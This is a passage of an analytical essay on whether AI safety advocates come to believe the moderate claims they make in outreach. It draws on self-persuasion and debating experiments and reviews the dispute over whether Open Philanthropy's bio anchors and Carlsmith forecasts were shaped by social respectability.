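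Before the debate, debaters' beliefs about the facts already leaned towards the side they had to argue, with a gap of about 7 percentage points between the two sides. For example, debaters who had to criticise the European Union's freedom of movement would have been more likely to believe a statistic about its unpopularity. Their confidence in the two sides differed by about 6 points. The side they had to argue had no clear effect on donations at that stage.

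Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the difference. Afterwards the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8, and neither had changed by a statistically significant amount. A small gap in donations had also become detectable. The debaters had been listening, since they could list more arguments for the opposing side than before. At the two online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions on the second day and found that about 80% of the post-debate gap remained, even though the debaters had argued about other subjects in between.

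These gaps are between people who argued opposite sides. Schwardmann and colleagues also questioned the judges, who had no side, and concluded that both teams moved about equally. A typical debater therefore moved only three or four points from a neutral position. The average effect was about a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies, perhaps partly because journals prefer striking results. But the gap in factual beliefs was still larger than the gap between debaters whose politics favoured the motion and those whose politics didn't.

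The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Being aware of the bias may not protect debaters much, since the judges, who came from the same debating community, predicted it and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs by about a third.

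Part of the effect came from preparation. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't allow for this when they judged which side was stronger. The researchers estimated that this imbalance explained 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. The effect also varied widely by topic. It was more than three times the average for a motion about private military companies and close to zero for several others, so we can't infer from these results how large it would be for AI.

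### What this predicts for an advocate

Suppose an advocate privately puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 60% but tells academics that AI will improve gradually. If the debating result carries over, one talk might lower the 60% to about 56%. This is a real change, but far too small to make the advocate believe in a slow takeoff instead.

But outreach lasts for years, so it matters a great deal whether the shifts add up. If every talk permanently removed another 3.5 points, the 60% would be almost gone after 17 talks. If only the first talk caused a drop and later ones maintained it, the advocate would stay near 56% indefinitely. The experiments can't distinguish between these cases, because Higgins and Rholes asked for one message, the students wrote once, and the debaters changed topic every round. Schwardmann and colleagues leave the effect of long-run persuasion goals to future research.

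Repeating a claim may make the speaker believe it more. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they encounter it again, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect across 182 studies and 31,184 participants. An advocate who gives the same talk fifty times also encounters its claims repeatedly, but finding a familiar sentence more plausible is very different from revising a forecast one has thought about for years.

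The research on shared reality predicts, more specifically, that softening a message should change advocates' own beliefs more when they respect the audience's judgment. An advocate who thinks machine-learning researchers are poor judges of long-term risk can soften a talk for them and keep the original belief, as the participants who wrote for an outsider did, but a doctoral student who admires those researchers is more likely to come to believe the softened version. A softened paper should also influence the people who wrote it more if the field welcomes it than if reviewers reject it, because the bias disappeared when the listener failed to identify the man. Softening a message for officials should likewise affect an advocate less, unless the advocate respects their judgment about AI.

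Higgins and Rholes's participants had no opinion of the man before they learned what the listener thought, and Echterhoff and colleagues say their experiments are about how people form a view, not how they check an existing one. An advocate who had argued about takeoff for years before doing any outreach should be harder to sway. But prior views don't protect people completely, since the students had firm opinions about their own fees and still shifted a little. Advocates also can't look up the answer on takeoff speed, and uncertainty is one of the conditions that leads people to rely on a shared view.

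Advocates also choose what to argue, so many who defend gradual progress may have already believed in it. Those who did may also defend it better. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly higher, though the evidence for this was weak. If academic audiences also respond better to sincere speakers, the most successful advocates of a gradual view would tend to be people who had always held it, and they could look just like people who had talked themselves into it.

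An advocate's colleagues may argue back, as Yudkowsky did with Christiano. The debating results are discouraging, because an hour of skilled opposition left the gap between the two sides about the same size. But debaters are trying to win, and Schwardmann and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply where people are trying to agree. Researchers who argue in private over several years, with no judge to impress, have a better chance of correcting one another. Offers to bet provide limited reassurance because they show only that a person is sincere. The debaters were apparently sincere too, since they gave slanted answers even when they were paid to be accurate.

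The most important difference is that these participants all asserted something, whereas the accident framing leaves out takeoff. By analogy with the students and debaters, researchers who write a paper about cleaning robots should come to think more highly of research on accidents, because they have argued for it. There is much less reason to expect them to start believing in slow takeoff, unless they have also been telling people that progress will be gradual.

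Omission could still affect belief through memory. *Creating shared memories in conversation*, a review of research on how people retell past events, discusses induced forgetting, in which repeating part of a story can make related parts harder to recall. An advocate who spent years rehearsing the case about accidents might find the arguments for a sudden intelligence explosion harder to recall, and therefore less convincing, without ever having denied them. This is speculative, and it should matter least for people whose colleagues keep raising those arguments.

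## The dispute over whether respectability bent private forecasts

If people's beliefs drift towards what they say, a forecaster who gives a number because it sounds reasonable may come to believe it. The best-documented dispute over whether this happened in AI safety concerns Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others think its staff settled on comfortable forecasts because the people around them approved of those forecasts.

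Most of the dispute is about timelines and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and very little is about takeoff speed. A funder could be wrong by twenty years about when AGI arrives and still be right about how fast AI advances afterwards. But late AGI, low risk and slow takeoff all sounded moderate to the same audiences, so a pressure that biased one of these beliefs could plausibly have biased the others.

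### Two forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI would become powerful enough to transform the economy. Her report became known as "bio anchors". Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains that it comes down to a division. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and how quickly the computation available to AI developers was growing. She counted better algorithms as growth too, since an algorithm that needs half the computation makes every computer worth two. If growth were steady, the wait would be:

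Years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra estimated the computation needed by averaging several guesses based on biology. One started from the human brain, and another from all the computing that animal brains have done in the course of evolution. The gap between the computation available and the computation needed was around twelve powers of ten. Closing it takes about 22 years if usable computation grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly as Cotra expected, and about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold, as Alexander says it did. Cotra's full model didn't assume steady growth, and its median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it up to 2040.

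She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles within four years, so her date is roughly the earliest point at which the four-year doubling in Christiano's test could begin. Someone could accept 2050 and still expect either kind of takeoff, because the date doesn't determine how soon a one-year doubling would follow.

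The other forecast came from Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose talk had come last in Gates and Burns's test on researchers. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised. He multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, a method critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. If there are six steps, the total is about 5% when each has a 60% chance, 12% at 70%, and 26% at 80%. A forecaster who lowers each estimate slightly, out of caution or a wish to seem sensible, therefore ends up with a much lower total, even though each estimate is reasonable.

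### The charge

The argument started in 2025 under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Shlegeris (2025) argued that people who press AI companies for small, cheap changes are better placed to think clearly than people who campaign for drastic ones. Yudkowsky offered Open Philanthropy as a counterexample. In his view "'moderates' are selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things", while social acceptability has no bearing on what is true. He thought a forecast of "AGI in 2050, 5% risk" had let people attend the right social gatherings without making anyone uncomfortable.

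Yudkowsky got two details wrong. He dated bio anchors to 2021, and he said that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anybody would try to build AI that acts on its own. A commenter pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build a much narrower class of system that outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how power works. Yudkowsky accepted both corrections. The second matters because his argument relies on the reports having been obviously foolish, and the misquotation made Carlsmith's look more foolish than it was. The commenter still thought that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, and had thought so when it came out.

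That December, Yudkowsky (2025) set out the charge in full in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and asked people to refute it. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists of Oxford had reached bad forecasts by invalid reasoning, let those forecasts control funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that applicants such as MIRI should address the worldview of the Cotra and Carlsmith reports. He asked whether anyone who expected AI sooner, or feared it more, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, and said he would not be impressed by evidence that the organisation had tolerated dissenters.

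Yudkowsky called the staff "very earnest" and did not accuse anyone of lying. He said they had underestimated how hard it is to form beliefs that don't depend on "what plays well with our funders and friends". This is close to self-persuasion, though friends can influence people who have never argued for a view to them. He also described a process that would change nobody's mind, in which researchers with acceptable views get the money and the rest learn what the funder likes to hear. When asked how much of the problem was selection and how much was researchers knowing where their money came from, he said he had no estimate.

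Others had made similar accusations. In an earlier forum discussion of forecasting, one commenter claimed that "respectability bias" easily outweighed whatever Open Philanthropy gained from its careful methods. The commenter's example was a write-up on the risks of nanotechnology that began with an American government definition and relied on reports from two national academies. The commenter thought its author had wanted official-looking sources more than accurate ones. But the commenter granted that Open Philanthropy was willing to explore strange topics, and said the bias was mainly in its style of reasoning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had shown that a respectable style can lead to a conclusion that isn't respectable.

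A reader of Alexander's post made the most specific claim, suggesting that the bottom line of bio anchors may have been "more or less already written by social pressures and vibes". If one input had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted others until the answer sounded reasonable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception, and suspected the same of Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

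There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy considered its reputation. In a separate discussion of Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter said that Open Philanthropy's own write-up of a grant to MIRI had considered anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The same commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI's staff as cranks when Open Philanthropy asked around, and that Open Philanthropy feared for its credibility. This second story is a rumour, and even if true, it shows only that reputation affected a grant, not a forecast, because a funder can distance itself from MIRI in public while agreeing with it in private.

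### What the defenders answered

A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and had some inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy's views, replied on LessWrong. The researcher agreed that if one had to attribute beliefs to the organisation in about 2020, they would be a median of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher didn't think Open Philanthropy had set out to promote those beliefs, and remembered nothing it had done mainly for that purpose. It published the reports so that other people could argue with them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had also disagreed with parts of the reports, similarly remembered them as earnest attempts to work out what was true.

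The Berkeley researcher also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the person didn't want grantees to fit their beliefs to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating. The refusal is good evidence that the organisation had noticed the danger Yudkowsky describes, although a grantee could easily guess its views from a published report with a date in it.

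The 2050 median may not have determined how Open Philanthropy spent its money. A funder that believed only in distant, unlikely dangers would have spent it very differently. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that he saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and that this belief mattered to how highly Open Philanthropy would prioritise the subject. Another LessWrong commenter had the impression that most of its AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the supposed house view, because staff thought they could do more good in those.

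Yudkowsky didn't accept this defence. He thought measured warnings did harm by displacing urgent ones, and compared giving them to a man in an expensive suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week. He also thought that grantees who heard their funder call the problem remote would tend to write papers that did more harm than good. Both complaints are about the effects of sounding moderate, so they could be right even if every forecast at Open Philanthropy was honest.

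Luke Muehlhauser partly answers the request for someone who feared AI more and had influence over grants. He made grants at Open Philanthropy, which he wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* has no single institutional view, and his own long-standing pessimism about superintelligence implied a risk far above 10%. However, he reported this pessimism in 2025, and he was less sure of it after allowing for other people's opinions. Such deference is reasonable for a forecaster, but it can also let a moderate consensus lower a frightening private estimate without anyone being dishonest.

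Matthews (2026) blames much of the past decade's scepticism about AI risk on this sort of deference to institutional consensus. A person who privately trusts the consensus makes this mistake as readily as one who fears the embarrassment of contradicting it.

### Where bio anchors went wrong

If social pressure had fixed Cotra's answer in advance, the errors in her inputs should look like adjustments made to reach it. Alexander found that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but had made a large error on algorithms. The figures below show each estimate as a yearly gain in efficiency.

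| Estimate | Time for the computation needed to halve | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra's assumptions | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Later estimate by Epoch, a research group | About 8 months | 3-fold |

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured how much less computation it took, between 2012 and 2019, to match an image-recognition program from 2012. In the comments, Alexander argued that theirs was the only study of its kind when Cotra wrote, so she had little room to distort the number. He was nearly right, but Cotra knew of one other, a 2013 paper by Katja Grace that covered six fields. She set it aside because most of it had little to do with machine learning. She relied on Christiano's reading of it, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

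But the study doesn't account for the whole error, because Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. She reasoned that they had looked at a narrow task with a clear score, which researchers could work on directly, and that a system that had to master many skills would probably improve more slowly. She also said that she had done very little research on the subject, and that some readers would reasonably adjust the number the other way. Later work showed that those readers would have been right, since algorithms improve faster on hard frontier tasks than on easier, older ones.

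This adjustment is the part of the forecast that a wish to sound sensible could have influenced, and its effect is fairly easy to estimate. Using Hernandez and Brown's own rate in the simple division above shortens the wait from about 22 years to 18, and using Epoch's rate shortens it to 13. Cotra's discretion added perhaps four years, and another five came from the study being a poor guide to frontier AI. Even if respectability explained all of her adjustment, it would explain less than half of the error from algorithms.

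Alexander's critic had a good answer to the claim that Cotra had little room to set her model differently. When she shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable person could evidently have set other parts of the model differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, had done so before ChatGPT. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on timelines, lowered her estimate of the computation required, and got a median of about 2030.

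Yudkowsky took this as proof that the method was worthless, since a forecaster who can get either 2030 or 2050 from it must be starting from intuition. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it weakens his argument about motive. If the same model can produce an alarming answer as easily as a comfortable one, a comfortable answer is poor evidence that its author was under social pressure. Kokotajlo had no attachment to late dates, so his praise also counts against the idea that the report was plainly absurd.

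It is also too early to say how wrong the forecast was. Matthew Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that 20% growth is an extreme standard, and that his own median for it was still about 2045. The commenter titotal argued that nobody could yet call the forecasts bad, because neither AGI nor the catastrophe had happened. But a forecaster can see before 2050 that inputs were wrong, and Alexander reports that a later version of the model gives 2030 with Epoch's figures.

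### Revisions that followed the mood

The same critic was also suspicious because Cotra and Carlsmith both revised their estimates in the direction that opinion was moving, towards earlier AI and greater danger. If social pressure had set the original estimates, a change in that pressure should have moved them, as seems to have happened.

A forecaster's move to shorter timelines is weak evidence that respectability bent their forecasts, because honest forecasters would have moved the same way. AI improved quickly after 2020, which gave people a reason to shorten their timelines and also made short timelines more acceptable to voice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster who follows the evidence had an 85% chance of shortening their timelines, and one who follows fashion had a 95% chance. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should raise the probability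 of fashion from 50% to just under 53% on learning that the forecaster revised downwards. Any plausible pair of numbers gives a similarly small change.

The timing of the revisions and the reasons given for them might separate the explanations better. Both revisions came before ChatGPT, and so before the biggest change in mood, as the critic acknowledged. That is modest evidence for independence, although short timelines had been gaining ground among AI safety researchers well before the public noticed. Cotra's stated reasons point the other way, since she attributed most of her revision to further thought and conversations, and less to events in the world. If events didn't prompt the change, it is a little suspicious that it matched the mood. But she was talking with people who followed AI closely, and they may have told her things she hadn't known.

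A better test would use a period when evidence and fashion favored different forecasts. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalled in a comment under Yudkowsky's post a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017. Some leading safety researchers argued then that AGI might be five years away, and DeepMind's Go programs had frightened people. The five-year forecasts turned out too aggressive. Forecasters who followed fashion should have shortened their timelines sharply in 2017 and lengthened them as the scare faded, while those who followed the evidence should have changed theirs much less. Nobody in the dispute produced a series of forecasts from those years showing who did which.

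### The report on takeoff speed

A report by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, is the only part of this dispute that bears directly on takeoff. It came out about two months after ChatGPT and extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research before it can do everything people can. In Alexander's account, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. A staff member trying to reassure respectable audiences would hardly have added that feedback loop, because it is what would drive an intelligence explosion.

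The Berkeley researcher thought it implausible that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until ChatGPT made such ideas acceptable, because reports of this kind took more than a year and went through a long expert review, and Davidson had probably been working on the subject since 2021. If the report had been held back, a timid bureaucracy would have had to notice the new mood, change its strategy, find the suppressed report and polish it for publication, all within two months. The researcher hadn't watched this report being written, but the argument is good. Davidson must have developed most of his case for faster change while it was still unfashionable.

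So the closest thing to a test on takeoff counts against the charge, but it is a single report. Davidson built it on a framework that assumes fairly smooth growth in computation, which leaves little room for the abrupt jump Yudkowsky expects. Respectability might have influenced Open Philanthropy's choice of framework rather than the answers it then gave. But Christiano had been defending smooth progress with detailed arguments for years, so the staff also had intellectual reasons to choose that framework.

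Yudkowsky's record on takeoff also limits how much his success on timelines proves. One commenter in the exchange under Shlegeris's post thought the clearest mistake on Yudkowsky's side was expecting AI to go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days or months. Instead, AI spent several years at middling competence. A fast takeoff from human level could still happen. But if respectability did push people towards expecting gradual progress before that point, it seems to have pushed them in the right direction.

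### Informed critics

Shlegeris originally argued that moderates' thinking can improve because of the people they talk to. He spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff, who know the technology well, will notice if he bluffs, and can attack a particular step in his argument. He expects to learn from them. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them. Campaigners for drastic measures mostly address officials and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to work to hold. Shlegeris thought this rewarded confidence and slogans, and that many such campaigners had become careless.

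Some readers thought he was focusing on questions because they were easier to answer. One said that nearly all these advantages apply even more strongly to physicists, because the benefits come from working on easier questions. It is easier to work out what a company could do cheaply to reduce risk than how to prevent a catastrophe, and expert listeners can correct errors only in their own field. A machine-learning researcher in 2016 could tell Amodei if a claim about reward hacking was wrong, but knew no more than he did about what happens after AI reaches human level. A moderate discussing takeoff would therefore have faced social pressure from a professional audience but received little correction from it.

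Another reader thought friendship was a bigger problem than Shlegeris allowed, because it is uncomfortable to believe that people you like are doing harm. Shlegeris had conceded that moderates can become too friendly to companies, and that working inside one carries substantial risks. Another commenter distinguished moderate strategies from moderate beliefs, and said that they themselves voted cautiously but held a ridiculous assortment of unusual opinions. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could think realistically about AI and arrive at moderate beliefs. The distinction still describes Muehlhauser fairly well.

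Shlegeris said that his argument had little to do with 2020, when hardly anybody was pressing AI companies for specific safety measures. It therefore doesn't defend the Cotra and Carlsmith reports, though these did face informed critics of a different kind. The Berkeley researcher recalled that one of Carlsmith's reviewers was Nate Soares of MIRI, who was very unlikely to find 5% reasonable. Yudkowsky published a long critique of bio anchors in 2021. By his account, it had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy, as he had predicted. His criticism couldn't have corrected Open Philanthropy's views if people there had already decided that he wasn't worth listening to.

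Yudkowsky's critique also turned out to be partly right and partly wrong. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably arrive before 2050, but notes that he expected a new paradigm to upset the calculation, and the existing paradigm had kept improving on trend up to early 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the model depended on a few shaky inputs, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Someone at Open Philanthropy who took every critic seriously would still have had to guess which objection mattered.

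### Alarming views also have an audience

The desire for approval could bias forecasts towards 2027 as well as towards 2050. Most people who work on AI risk have colleagues who share their worries, and readers and donors who expect to hear that the matter is urgent. Commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that many communities deferred to Open Philanthropy, and that LessWrong's readers similarly deferred to Yudkowsky. In both cases, people tended to underestimate how much they deferred.

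One of these commenters listed the most prominent recent forecasts. *AI 2027* was the AI safety community's most successful piece of public writing. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by a former OpenAI researcher, also predicted AGI by 2027. Anthropic expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027. Making alarming forecasts did not hurt their authors' standing. A company may also find it easier to raise money if it says its product will soon outthink everyone. The commenter thought these dates would probably be much too early, and that Cotra would then deserve credit for resisting them.

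Yudkowsky's own forecasts are less clear. In 2017 he took an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted about whether a child conceived that month would live to start kindergarten in 2028. Neither was entirely serious. He said his real reply to Cotra had been that nobody knew, but that if he had to name a direction, her dates were too late. The commenter objected that this let him call other people fools without risking a date of his own. The commenter also guessed that his implied forecasts would look better than Cotra's only if an AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before about 2037.

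Bad judgment can also be explained without respectability. A commenter on *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment* complains that critics dwell on how long Karnofsky was mistaken about AGI and forget that MIRI, for about as many years, planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. The commenter says that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that plan. Nobody at MIRI adopted it to impress computer scientists. The simplest explanation is that people are bad at strategy in unfamiliar territory, whether or not they care about their reputations.

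### What private forecasts could settle

The most useful evidence in the exchange came from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In 2017 he asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each year, without seeing each other's. When Yudkowsky accused Oxford's effective altruists of holding late timelines, Ord looked up the curves and reported the eight median dates: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their midpoint was 2034, sixteen years before Cotra's median.

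This refutes the claim about Oxford, at least for the people in that room. They weren't trying to please the public, and they wrote the dates down years before such dates were fashionable outside the field. But 2017 was also the year of the timelines scare, so the curves may partly reflect that alarm. Ord's figures also leave out Bostrom, who didn't take part, and they are about Oxford, while the charge is mainly about Open Philanthropy.

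MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Her footnotes mentioned advisers with shorter timelines. A LessWrong commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 at which about two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously and insisted on secrecy. They said they feared that others would hear that AI was coming soon, conclude that it was important to get involved, and ignore the danger, a reason unrelated to ridicule.

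If these recollections are accurate, they are evidence against self-persuasion, because people whose private timelines stayed shorter than the published ones had not talked themselves into the published ones. The organisation might still have given the public a misleading impression without its staff changing their own beliefs. But people gave these recollections after short timelines had become common, when it is easy for them to remember being less wrong than they were.

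Dated records could be better evidence for deciding between the explanations. Open Philanthropy's staff may have private forecasts, old emails or early versions of Cotra's spreadsheet that show what they believed and when.

| What the records might show | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Private dates were earlier than the published one and stayed earlier | Cautious presentation, with belief unaffected |
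| Private dates began earlier and moved later after the report came out | Self-persuasion, or honest persuasion by the report's arguments |
| Private dates matched the published one from the start | Sincerity, though earlier social influence remains possible |
| Inputs changed after Cotra saw an answer that sounded too early | A bottom line chosen in advance |

The second pattern would need more work, because people can move towards the conclusion they publish whether the argument for it is good or merely flattering. It would help to compare Cotra's colleagues who promoted the report with those who read it but never defended it in public. Both groups met the same arguments, so a larger shift among the promoters would suggest that speaking for the forecast had made them believe it. The shift would probably be small, given how little the debaters in Schwardmann's tournaments moved, and Open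 Philanthropy may not have employed enough people for the comparison to detect it.

None of this would reveal much about takeoff unless the records covered it separately. Ord's participants drew curves for when AGI would arrive, but nobody in the dispute has produced similar curves for how long takeoff would last. The people to ask would be those who wrote about accidents for academics from 2016 onwards. If any of them recorded in 2014, 2018 and 2022 how many months or years they expected takeoff to last, those estimates would be better evidence about gradual framings than everything written about bio anchors.
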